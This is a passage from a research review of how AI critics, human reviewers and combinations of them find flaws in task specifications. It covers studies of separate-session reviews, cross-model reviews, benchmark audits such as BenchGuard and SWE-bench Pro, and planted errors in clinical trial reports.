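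People who go first can also lose attention as they work. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes reviewers checking AI-generated video advertisements for errors. When one reviewer worked without the AI's findings, the share of scenes they marked as showing the product wrongly fell from 25% in the first 20 advertisements to 12% in the last 20, and their median time per advertisement fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings visible, they marked between 50% and 61% throughout. These figures come from only one person, and the higher ones may include false alarms that the reviewer accepted. A team with a dozen specifications could avoid the problem by spreading the reviews over several days.

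In a third arrangement, people decide only the cases where the model is unsure. Jain and colleagues tested this by having a model judge whether 1,918 sentences from AI answers were accurate. The model researched each sentence 50 times and took the most common verdict, and the share of runs that gave that verdict was its confidence. Where confidence was 62% or lower, which was the case for 280 sentences, people decided by majority vote instead. They were right on 71.3% of those sentences, compared with 60.5% for the model, which raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

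Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people could also see the search results and quotations that the model had found. Also showing them the model's reasoning and verdict was less useful, because people then followed the model when it was wrong. The quotations helped when the model was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A critic of specifications could quote the two sentences that conflict, or show the low-effort submission that passes, and leave out its opinion of how serious the problem is.

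In a later round, the same pool of people had become more accurate without help, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Adding the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence to the quotations made people less accurate than those who had no help.

An author could apply this arrangement to a specification by running the critic ten times, accepting the comments that appear in nearly every run, and examining the ones that appear in only a few. But this saves little work, since the author still has to read the accepted comments to act on them. And like comparing independent readings, it can't reveal an assumption that the critic and the author share. Jain and colleagues didn't face this problem because their model had to give a verdict on every sentence.

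A team with only a few specifications probably does best if a colleague reads the text first and writes down any flaws, while the critic reviews it separately. The author then goes through both lists. The colleague is less likely to share the author's assumptions, and the critic's list can't steer the colleague's attention. No experiment has compared this arrangement with the alternatives on task specifications, and the medical trial gives some reason to doubt that the order matters much.

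### Teaching the critic from the author's decisions

A person's decisions about one specification can also improve the critic's comments on the next. Unterbusch and Vogelsang tested this idea in *Context-Adaptive Requirements Defect Prediction through Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026), using 1,266 requirements from Mercedes-Benz. Each contained a vague word such as "certain" or "appropriate", and the company's testers had decided whether the word was a defect in that sentence. The testers counted "certain crash levels" as a defect because nothing defined the levels. They accepted "the appropriate audio output of the selected occupants" because the context made clear which output was meant.

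In the method, a model writes a sentence of reasoning and then decides whether the word is a defect. A person accepts or corrects both, and the result joins a pool of examples. For each new requirement, the model receives the 12 most similar examples from the pool, six defects and six harmless cases. The method works without training the model.

Without examples, GPT-4.1 mini flagged most requirements as defective, with a recall of 0.997 and a precision of 0.573. A pool of 20 examples raised precision to 0.679 and lowered recall to 0.972. Half of the 1,266 requirements were defective, so false alarms fell from about 470 to 290, while missed defects rose from about 2 to 18. Larger pools added little. Examples that included the decision but not the reasoning were less effective, with a precision of 0.634 and a recall of 0.902.

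Unterbusch and Vogelsang ran this experiment without users. They used the testers' existing labels as the feedback, had a model write reasoning to fit each label, and checked the reasoning themselves. Real reviewers would be less consistent and might tire of correcting explanations. The task was also narrower than reviewing a specification, because the model was given the word to judge and didn't have to search for flaws.

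The method could still suit a team that writes many similar specifications. An author who deletes a comment would add a sentence explaining why, such as "our agents always receive the questions along with the answers", and the critic would receive that explanation the next time a similar comment came up. But if the author wrongly rejected the comment that a false answer may be an honest mistake, the critic's next review would start from an example that treats such labels as sound.

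## Whether a new session, a different model or a stronger model makes the difference

Most comparisons of separate critics with self-critique change the session, the model and the model's strength together, so a better result from the separate critic doesn't show which change mattered. Suppose a researcher drafts the sample statement with Claude, then pastes it into a new chat with a GPT model, which points out that the agent never receives the questions. The GPT model may have noticed the gap because it hasn't seen the conversation in which the researcher supplied the questions, because it has different weights and doesn't share Claude's assumptions, or because it is a better reviewer.

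How much a team should spend depends on whether a new session is enough or a different or stronger model is needed. A new session with the same model costs almost nothing, while the strongest models cost several times as much as cheaper ones. Using another company's model may also mean sending unpublished research to a second firm.

### Starting a new session

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, kept the model the same and changed the session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean (ten short programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts), then planted five errors in each: a wrong fact, a contradiction, something that would fail in its intended setting, a passage readers could misunderstand, and an omission. One script, for example, credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic created. Claude then reviewed each text three times in each of four ways, and a program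 matched its comments to the 150 planted errors.

| How Claude reviewed the text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The new session clearly beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but its lead over a single review in the same session could easily be chance (p = 0.26).

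The first version of the paper claimed that the new session beat all three alternatives and came first in every run. But the statistical tests covered only the first run, in which new-session reviews scored 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two. Song withdrew those claims in the revision. He also excluded one run of single reviews because 92% of its comments appeared word for word in the script that created the result files. With that run included, the new session's advantage over a single review would have been significant, so the conclusion depends on the judgment that the run's records were bad.

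Even the surviving result is less clear than it looks, because the second review asked Claude to focus on parts it hadn't mentioned the first time, according to prompts Song later published. A model that followed this instruction would leave out errors it had already reported, so its second list could score badly and still be useful.

A fairer measure is how many different errors two reviews find between them. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reports that in the first run, two reviews in the same session found 53 of the 150 errors, and two in separate new sessions found 64. Song didn't test this difference, and new sessions did better in the first run than in any other. Claude also wrote mostly in English in new sessions and in Korean otherwise. The matching program looked for Korean keywords, so it may have missed some correct comments in English.

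Song expected new sessions to help partly because the model would receive the text as someone else's, which might remove the blind spot that Tsui found. The experiment didn't measure that effect. It also provides little evidence about gaps that the model overlooks because the conversation fills them in, since Claude planted the errors in separate sessions after writing the texts. A new session should still help with those gaps. For other flaws, a single self-review may work about as well in the original session.

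### Changing the model

In the later paper, Song gave the same 30 texts to three outside reviewers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each reviewed the texts with and without the requests that had produced them. Together with the four kinds of Claude review, this made ten conditions and 900 review sessions. The table gives F1 scores. The first three reviewers in the table saw only the text.

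| Reviewer | All texts | Programs | Tutorials | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | 28.6% | 40.7% | 24.5% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 23.4% | 38.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 29.8% | 40.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4, also shown the request | 32.3% | 37.2% | 42.1% | 15.4% |

Across all texts, GPT-5.4's lead over Claude was not significant. On the tutorials, which are the closest of the three kinds of text to a task specification, the six outside-model conditions scored between 30.1% and 42.1%, and the four Claude conditions between 17.4% and 24.5%. Song didn't test this gap for significance. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside reviewer overall, did better than Claude on the tutorials, so greater ability probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Claude may have overlooked errors in the tutorials because it had written them, though it had also written the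 programs, on which it did best.

The best evidence for using two models comes from combining their reviews. In the first run, Claude's new-session review found 56 errors, GPT-5.4's found 64, and 35 were on both lists. Together they found

56 + 64 − 35 = 85

of the 150 errors, or 56.7%. Two new-session reviews by Claude found only 64, or 42.7%, and this difference was significant.

The two models still missed many of the same errors, evidently because some were hard for both. If they had missed errors independently, they would both have found about 56 × 64 / 150 = 24 of them, and together they would have found 96 different errors.

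Much of the mixed pair's advantage could also come from GPT-5.4 being better than Claude at reviewing these texts. One GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Claude reviews. On the 29 texts with complete records, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. So the experiment supports replacing one of two Claude reviews with a GPT-5.4 review, but it doesn't show that a mixed pair beats two GPT-5.4 reviews.

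Having GPT-5.4 write some of the tutorials would help to settle this. If GPT-5.4 is simply the better reviewer, it should also beat Claude on those tutorials, but if authorship matters, Claude should catch up or overtake it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses a similar design, in which models check their own solutions, those of related models, and those of unrelated ones. Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison for audio, with mixed results.

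Changing the model helped least with omissions. Claude's new-session reviews found 19% of them, and GPT-5.4, which also had the request, found 21%. The differences were larger for wrong facts (48% for Claude and 58% for GPT-5.4), contradictions (37% and 53%) and things that would fail in their intended setting (13% and 26%). Both models were least likely to find omissions and failures in setting, which are the nearest equivalents of missing requirements and hidden assumptions. Outside models also raise some false alarms of their own.

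These results need independent confirmation. Song is the only author of both papers, neither has gone through formal peer review, and all the texts are in Korean. The matching program could credit a comment for naming the right line even if it described the wrong problem. Song also reanalysed public data from older models. In that data, replacing one of two same-model checks with a check by another model changed recall by 0.5 points, a difference well within what chance could produce.

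### Whether the critic has to be stronger

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the role of ability, because its critic was cheaper than most of the agents it reviewed. The study compared 17 ways of checking the work of seven coding agents, using about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. Terminal-Bench tasks are carried out on a computer's command line, and SWE-bench Verified tasks are repairs to real software.

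In eight of the designs, the agent had to check its own work when it tried to finish. In four others, the software running the agent passed the work to a separate critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, which started in a new session. The critic could run its own tests but couldn't change the work. The agent read the critic's findings and then revised the work.

| Who checked | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
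|---|---|---|
| The agent, on finishing | +0.7 to +6.0 points | −0.5 to +6.2 points |
| A separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 points | +3.9 to +6.6 points |

The ranges show average gains over the same agents without added checks. The separate critic was more reliable, although the best form of self-checking nearly matched it on SWE-bench Verified. Including revisions, the critic added at most 25% to the total cost, while the most demanding self-checks, which rejected the agent's first attempt to finish, added 48% to 76%.

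One of the agents wrote a pattern for extracting dates from log files, tested it and declared the job done. The critic then tried a line with the date before the network address, and the pattern missed the date. The agent had assumed a fixed order, and its own tests relied on the same assumption.

The critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, costs less than a quarter as much per word of output as Qwen3.7-Max, one of the agents. If price is a guide to ability, a critic can therefore help without being the strongest model available. The critic also wasn't consistently less useful to agents from its own model family. Averaged over the four critic designs, the two Qwen agents gained about 15 and 10 points on Terminal-Bench, more than any of the other five agents, but only about 1 and 4 points on SWE-bench Verified.

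The experiment still doesn't separate the effect of a new session from the effect of a different model, because no agent's work went to a new session of the same agent. The results for individual agents are also noisy because there were so few tasks.

### What to show the critic

A critic in a new session has only what it is given. When Song withheld the original request, F1 fell by 0.2 points for GPT-5.4 and rose by 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song didn't test these small changes for significance, and the gain for Flash shrinks to 0.9 if failed sessions count as zero. Claude's new-session reviews also scored higher without the request, though again the difference could be chance.

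The averages may hide larger effects. When it had the request, GPT-5.4 did 7.4 points better on programs but 10.4 points worse on scripts. Song hypothesizes that a reviewer with the request may check the text against it and overlook other errors.

Zhang and colleagues gave the critic the task and the agent's changes, with or without a full record of how the agent had worked. They also had the critic start either from the task's requirements alone or from both the requirements and the agent's claims about its work. The full record helped on Terminal-Bench but not consistently on SWE-bench Verified, and it raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43%. On a third set of tasks, building visual and interactive pages, human raters preferred the results when the critic hadn't seen the record. Starting from the requirements alone did slightly better in three of the four comparisons on the coding benchmarks.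 The researchers recommend giving the critic the task and the changes.

For a specification, the closest equivalent is to give the critic the draft and a short statement of its purpose, without the conversation that produced it. The statement can help the critic find some flaws but cause it to miss others, so a team could run one review with it and another without it. None of these experiments tested that arrangement.

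### More reviews, more models or better instructions

Extra reviews help, but the gains shrink quickly. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, agents solved 62.7% of the Terminal-Bench tasks after one round with one critic, 65.6% after two rounds and 66.1% after four. In a single round, they solved 64.4% with two critics and 65.8% with four. Four critics in one round cost 19% less overall than four rounds with one critic. The agent revised its work between rounds, so the critic had something new to check, unlike in Song's second review. In Song's experiment, adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to the mixed pair raised the total number of errors found from 85 to 87.

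More reviews also mean more false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured both detected flaws and false alarms in short programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Dong selected 110 programs that passed the tests shown to the model but failed hidden ones, and 150 that passed both. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra reviewed each program eight times, and a program counted as flagged if any review reported a problem serious enough to block it.

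A single reading flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs on average. Eight readings together flagged 30.0%, but also 16.0% of the programs that passed every test. Even the eighth reading helped, since 17 faulty programs were each flagged by only one reading, and leaving out a reading at random would lose an average of 17/8, or about two programs in 110. As readings were added, recall rose by roughly 1.7 percentage points for every point that the false alarm rate rose.

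Adding models raised both figures further, but one sentence of instruction had a larger effect on recall:

| Reviews of each program | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra, 8 readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Three models, 20 readings in total | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, 8 readings, told to find what the visible tests miss | 60.9% | 36.7% |

Adding the sentence caught more faulty programs than adding two models, at about the same rate of false alarms, though Dong didn't compare the two results directly. The comparison still supports adversarial reading, because the same model did much better when given a general instruction about where to look. However, the model may flag a program for the wrong reason. When a model revised programs once after adversarial reviews, they passed the hidden tests only 5.4 percentage points more often than after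 ordinary reviews, a difference that could be due to chance.

The effect of a stronger model depended on how Dong counted flags. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from the same company as the program writer, flagged 4 of the 110 faulty programs in eight readings, against 33 for GPT-5.6-Terra. But Sonnet was much less likely to call a problem serious. When any comment counted as a flag, Sonnet flagged 59.1% of the faulty programs and GPT-5.6-Terra 34.5%, but Sonnet also raised more false alarms. Dong also ran Sonnet at a setting that makes its answers nearly identical each time, so repeated readings added little.

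A fair comparison of critics needs similar false-alarm rates, and the comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6-Terra comes closest to this. With four readings each, Astra flagged 11.5 percentage points more of the faulty programs than Terra, with nearly the same false-alarm rate. This is some evidence that a stronger model helps, though Dong labels the comparison exploratory.

### What no reviewer finds

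Three models missed 57 of the 110 faulty programs in all 20 readings. Two models later examined these cases and agreed that in 44 of them, the task description didn't settle what the program should do, so the reviewers had no written requirement to check the program against.

Dong tested this by having a model add one rule to the descriptions of 32 such programs. The model saw the inputs that caused the failures but not the correct outputs. With the added rule, reviewers identified the fault in nine programs, compared with none when they had the original description or a version with an irrelevant addition of the same length. For the other 23 programs, the model had guessed a rule that contradicted the hidden tests. The nine successes came from only five programming problems, too few to rule out chance (p = 0.06). Dong also used models for all the ratings, including the AI agent that ran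 the studies.

Changing models will also help less if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, against 13% at random.

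More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement by about 2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. On the larger one, a shared company or architecture mattered more. A team that picks the two strongest models from different companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

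These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some benchmark answer keys are wrong, and on those questions accurate models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong together. Multiple-choice questions also offer only a few ways to be wrong, whereas a reviewer can overlook a flaw in a specification for many reasons.

### When the critic is the same model as the agent

The same model may review a specification and carry it out, even if a person or another model wrote it. It is then likely to interpret an unclear sentence the same way in both roles, and so fail to report it as unclear. No study has tested this directly, but there is evidence that a model can settle on a single wrong reading.

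In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) had three models each write ten programs for each of 378 tasks. Other researchers had rewritten the task descriptions to make them ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. In 23% to 55% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically and failed the original tests. With the original descriptions, this happened in about 10% of cases.

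One original task asks for the largest value in a list of integers, decimals and text. All ten programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote returned the largest number, but the tests expected the largest integer. Someone who saw only the programs would have no reason to suspect a flaw in the description.

Asking a model for many more programs would help, but a team would need about 300 matching programs in a row to be 95% confident that a different reading would turn up less than 1% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%.

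Having the model ask for clarification doesn't fully solve the problem. Richter and Papadakis let GPT-4.1-mini ask a simulated user a question whenever its programs disagreed. Its success rate on the ambiguous tasks rose from 36% to 51%, still below the 76% it achieved with the original descriptions. In 23% of the ambiguous tasks, it settled on a wrong reading at the start and asked no questions.

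If the critic and the agent both took "item" in the sample statement's "one item in five" to mean a single answer, the critic would approve the sentence. A different model might take it to mean a whole question and expose the ambiguity, but it might also share the first model's reading. Richter and Papadakis tested each model separately, so their results don't show how often models agree on a wrong interpretation.

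One advantage of using the agent's own model as a critic is that it can help predict what the agent will do. For example, if the model wrote code that split the data some other way, an author who wanted whole questions held out would see the mistake at once.

The sentence is still worth rewriting even if the code happens to match what the author wanted. A specification that works only because one model reads it correctly could fail when the team switches to a newer agent.

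## Whether results on code and mathematics hold for written specifications

Most of the evidence on critics comes from code and mathematics, where people can check what a critic reports. If a critic claims that a program crashes when it receives an empty list, anyone can run the program with that input. If it claims that one step of a calculation is wrong, someone with the right training can redo the step. A claim that the phrase "one item in five" is ambiguous in a specification is much harder to check, because ambiguity depends on the readers as well as the text.

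When answers can be checked, developers can train critics on the results, as Xie and colleagues did by running every revised program against tests, and researchers can measure how often a critic is right. Neither is usually possible with task specifications. Critics could therefore be worse at reviewing specifications than at reviewing code, and researchers would have trouble finding out.

Reviewing a written specification still involves much of the same work as reviewing code or mathematics. Any reviewer has to figure out what the author wanted, remember what they read three pages earlier, and notice what is missing. A model that can do this for a program might also do it for a research briefing.

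The closest evidence comes from audits of AI benchmarks. A benchmark task is a written specification, often in plain language, but an auditor can compare it with its tests or answer key.

### Comparing an instruction with its solution

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a system that uses language models to look for mistakes in benchmarks for AI agents. Each benchmark task has an instruction, a reference solution (a program that produces the expected answer), a script that grades the agent's output, and a description of the computing environment.

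BenchGuard gives a model the instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment in a single request. The model works out what the instruction asks for, then checks whether the reference solution does it and whether the grading script measures it. Next, it looks for gaps and contradictions in the instruction and for problems in the environment, such as missing software. Finally, it merges any complaints that a single fix would resolve and cites the lines that support each one.

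The request is also meant to prevent a common type of useless comment, in which the model reports a missing detail that an agent could find by opening the files, such as a column name. When the instruction leaves out a detail, the model has to consider whether the files would settle it and report the gap only if they would not, as with the choice of a statistical threshold.

In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, one instruction specifies the file ecg_1000hz.csv, but the reference solution reads bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv. Another requires a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grading script checks for ordinary names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instruction exactly would fail. Several rounds of human review had missed both mistakes.

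Tu and colleagues reported 12 defects in this benchmark, and its authors confirmed all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 10 of the 12, and four other models identified 7 each. However, the team had found the 12 through its own audit, so the list leaves out any flaw the audit missed. The confirmation is good evidence that the 12 flaws are real, but they cannot be used to estimate what share of all the flaws BenchGuard finds.

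BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, provides a better test of recall. Experts had reviewed 50 of its tasks without BenchGuard and revised 17 of them. Tu and colleagues broke these revisions down into 24 issues, of which 20 (83.3%) were identified by at least one of the five models. The whole audit cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes.

That figure pools five critics, which returned 383 comments in total. The best single model, again Opus 4.6, identified 13 of the 24 issues (54.2%). A later version of the method lets a coding agent explore the files. With this version, OpenAI's Codex identified 20 issues on its own and Anthropic's Claude Code identified 14.

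The count also depends on what qualifies as a match. A model judged whether each comment described the same problem as an expert's revision, and the five critics had 20, 19 or 17 exact matches depending on which of three models judged. Several of the paper's authors work at Phylo, the company that published the expert revisions, which is a possible conflict of interest.

Most encouragingly for specifications, 21 of the 24 issues were gaps or ambiguities in the instruction, which are flaws in prose much like the ambiguous "item" in the sample statement. For example, one task required an "average density" but did not specify whether to calculate it across the whole genome or to average the figures for separate chromosomes.

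But the models could also see the reference solution, which can reveal unstated assumptions. One instruction asked for a comparison of gene activity between patients and healthy people. The reference program adjusted for sex, which the instruction never mentioned. Whoever wrote the program may have thought the adjustment too obvious to state, but a model could find the gap by comparing the instruction with the code.

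All five models missed one issue, an unclear use of "frequency ratio". For three other issues, they pointed to the right area but not the exact problem. Tu and colleagues attribute these three partial misses to conventions of the field, which comparing files does not reveal.

The experts also missed five probable defects, which the team found among 272 comments that matched no expert revision. In one case, a reference program drops two samples that the instruction doesn't mention, and all five models flagged this. Most of the other comments were general complaints about grading, objections to defensible scientific choices, or requests for information that the agent already had. Sorting the comments took less than an hour.

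### When a failure is the task's fault

An auditor also needs a rule for deciding whether an attempt failed because of the agent or because of a flaw in the task. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) have an auditor model predict what five competent developers who know the subject would produce if given only the instruction. If the tests would reject most of their solutions, the task counts as flawed.

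A flaw is major if even an expert could not make up for the missing or misleading information. It is minor if a competent developer could work out what the tests check for, but only with deliberate effort. Under this rule, a hard task with a clear instruction has no flaw, and neither does a vague instruction that everyone in the field would handle the same way.

In one task, the agent must run Windows 3.11 in an emulator and set it up so that other programs can send it keystrokes. The test checks for a control connection at one file path, which the instruction doesn't give. The emulator offers many valid ways to send keystrokes, so competent developers would have no reason to choose that path. The auditor rated the missing path a major flaw, and a human reviewer agreed.

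Wang and colleagues applied the rule to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks using Claude Opus 4.7, at roughly $0.60 per task. The model flagged major flaws in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor flaws in another 15.1%.

To estimate precision, people reviewed 56 of the major findings, drawn from 12 prominent benchmarks. They judged 73% correct and 91% at least partly correct. For 30 minor findings, they judged 63% correct and 83% at least partly correct. Precision was higher when the auditor could also read records of agents attempting the tasks. People then judged 23 of 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified correct.

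The team's best evidence on recall comes from Terminal-Bench 2. The benchmark's maintainers had fixed 21 separate issues in its tasks without seeing the audit. The auditor identified 14 of them, or 17 including partial matches. These flaws occurred naturally and people considered them worth fixing, so they are a more realistic test than planted flaws. But here too the auditor had records of agents' attempts, which don't exist for a new specification. Across several benchmarks, an auditor without such records flagged only about half of the major issues it flagged with them.

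A mathematics problem can have a checkable answer and still be unclear. Mathematics benchmarks had the smallest share of tasks with major flaws, at 13.2%, but about 65% of those flaws were in the instructions. A critic that is good at checking calculations may still miss a badly worded problem.

The audit reported major flaws in 42.2% of 3,900 tasks from safety and alignment benchmarks, the largest share of any group. These benchmarks are the closest in the audit to alignment specifications, but the figure is hard to trust because none of the 12 benchmarks that people checked was in this group.

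Results also vary widely within the group. The auditor reported major flaws in 115 of 116 tasks in PrefCleanBench and 197 of 200 in BenchmarkCards, but in only 12 of 150 in DeceptionBench. When the auditor reports major flaws in nearly every task in a benchmark, the cause is probably something the tasks share. It could be a real fault in the grading or a misunderstanding that the auditor repeated for every task.

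Wang and colleagues also left out benchmarks whose tasks have no verifiable answer, because their rule compares the instruction with what the tests accept. Nobody can judge whether five developers would pass a task without knowing what counts as passing.

### Several counts of the same benchmark's flaws

SWE-bench Pro shows how much auditors can disagree even when every task has tests and a reference solution. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks, as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes, and withdrew the recommendation.

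An automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In the first review, AI agents studied each task several times, with access to the surrounding code and the ability to run tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review put the number of broken tasks at 200, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks to be broken, or 34.1%.

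Where the agents had identified a particular kind of flaw, the engineers' labels overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. This measures whether they agreed on the kind of flaw, which is a stricter test than whether they agreed that the task had one.

OpenAI describes four main kinds of flaw:

- Tests that are too strict require details that the instruction never mentions, so they reject correct programs.
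- Underspecified instructions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- Tests with low coverage check too little, so an incomplete program can pass.
- Misleading instructions point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instruction specifies a single space, although the hidden test requires two. An agent that follows the instruction exactly will fail.

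The agents and the engineers differed most on tests with low coverage. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% for the agents. These tasks are the closest to a specification with a loophole, because poor work can pass. The gap may exist partly because investigators learn a lot from failed attempts, and a test that accepts too much produces fewer of them.

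Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the audit doesn't show how many broken tasks the filter missed. If one in ten of those 445 tasks was also broken, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 293, or 40% of the benchmark.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the whole benchmark.

| Audit | What it counted | Share of tasks |
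|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Major flaws | 11.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Major or minor flaws | 31.1% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* | Tasks that cannot be solved as written | 15% to 24% |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Broken tasks | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Broken tasks | 34.1% |

Some of this spread comes from different definitions of a broken task. OpenAI counts a task with low test coverage as broken, although an agent can still solve it. Even so, the estimates differ by a factor of three for tasks where anyone can read the tests and run the solution. Reviewers of a research briefing would probably disagree even more about which gaps matter.

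### Planted errors in reports of medical trials

Unlike code, reports of medical trials can't be checked by running them, so they are a useful test of whether models can review prose. In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint on medRxiv, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*. According to Geekweek, a Polish technology site, the team repeated a 2008 experiment in which 607 reviewers assessed three trial reports containing planted errors, such as a faulty method of assigning patients to treatments.

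The human reviewers had found 27% of the errors. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, and the weakest of the 15 models found more than half. None of the models had special training in reviewing medical papers.

The comparison with people is unfair because nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error or told them that the papers contained planted ones. A reviewer who found one serious flaw could recommend rejection and stop there, while a model keeps looking. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the same point to *Science*. The models also benefited from newer guidelines for running trials, some of which were not yet in common use in 2008.

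The models may also have seen the old papers during training. To address this, the team planted errors in 58 trial reports from 2026, most of which came out after the models' training ended. The best result was 99%, so memory probably doesn't explain the high scores. The models also reported problems in 14% to 29% of unaltered controls, though some of those problems may have been real.

This is strong evidence that current models can find flaws in technical prose without being trained as critics. It is weaker evidence about specifications, because medical trials follow well-established rules. A model that knows the rules for assigning patients to treatments can compare a report with them, much as BenchGuard compares an instruction with a reference solution.

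Older results suggest that rules help but are not always enough. *A new peer reviewer?* (Lettner, Ostojic and colleagues) compared AI models with people at judging the risk of bias in trials. The models agreed completely on two questions with clear rules, but had more trouble where the answer depended on context. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested models using a standard checklist for reporting trials. The models recognised items that a report covered well but did not reliably detect omissions or flawed methods. The newer models in the medRxiv study are much stronger, but they were looking for planted errors, which may be easier to find than natural omissions.

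The same model can look far less impressive when it has no list of errors to find. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examines a widely shared claim that Claude Opus 5.5 found 872 "major errors" in published astrophysics papers. Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, checked a few of these in papers he knew.

One alleged error was a paper's claim that its simulations matched observations of how galaxies evolve. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. The proposed correction relied heavily on a single method of calibration, which astronomers generally avoid because any one method is unreliable. Durrett concludes that many of the 872 alleged errors were the model's mistakes. Torrey looked at too few to say how many, but in his example there was no answer key, so deciding whether the comment was right took an expert who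 knew how the field handles calibration.

### What an open alignment problem lacks

None of the studies found so far tests critics on the statement of an open alignment problem, one that nobody has solved to experts' satisfaction. The closest are the audits of benchmarks and trial reports, but in each of these the critic could compare the text with a grader, a reference solution or a known standard.

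By definition, an open problem has no reference solution. It may have a grader, but the grader often only approximates a goal that nobody can measure directly. Alignment research also lacks established rules for writing task statements comparable to those for medical trials.

This matters more for some flaws than for others, as the sample statement shows. Suppose an auditor like BenchGuard had the statement, the data and the grading script.

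| Flaw in the sample statement | Comparison that could expose it |
|---|---|
| The agent needs activations it doesn't have | The instruction with the list of materials |
| The questions are missing | The instruction with the data |
| "One item in five" is ambiguous | The instruction with code that splits the data |
| The score ignores how rare deception is | The description of everyday traffic with the labels, plus some arithmetic |
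| Unlimited runs allow a lucky score | None, because the script follows the rule as written |
| Honest mistakes count as deception | None, because the instruction, data and script all agree |

The last two flaws are the hardest for this method because the files are consistent with each other. The instruction defines false answers as deceptive, the data label them that way, and the script rewards a detector that agrees with the labels. VERIMED's solver had a similar limitation, since a wrong requirement can be consistent with all the others. A critic has to compare the labels with what deception actually is to see the problem.

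The real briefing by Chen and colleagues had clear rules and a grader that worked as the briefing described. Comparing the briefing with the grader would therefore not have exposed the missing rule on re-runs or the weak test for lost abilities. A critic might still have found these flaws by thinking about what an agent could do or how much data the test needed.

Benchmark audits also focus on graders that reject correct work. Three of BenchGuard's five categories of grading flaw cover only this problem. With alignment tasks, the concern is more often that poor work passes, and OpenAI's agents reported flaws that allow this less than half as often as its engineers did. A critic's high precision in finding flaws that reject correct work is therefore only modest evidence that it would find flaws that let poor work pass.

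The audits are still relevant to alignment, because many alignment tasks come with data, code and a scoring script, and mistakes in those can waste as much time as mistakes in a coding benchmark. The results support using a critic to check that all the parts of a task are consistent, but they give much less reason to trust a critic that reports no problems with the goal itself.

### Supplying something to compare

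An author can supply part of what is missing by writing a rough solution before the review. For the sample statement, this could be a short program that loads the answers, splits them, trains a very simple detector and prints its score. If the program holds out whole questions while the text specifies "one item in five", a critic can notice the difference.

A rough solution reveals assumptions that the author acted on but didn't write down, though not a mistaken belief that appears in both the specification and the solution.

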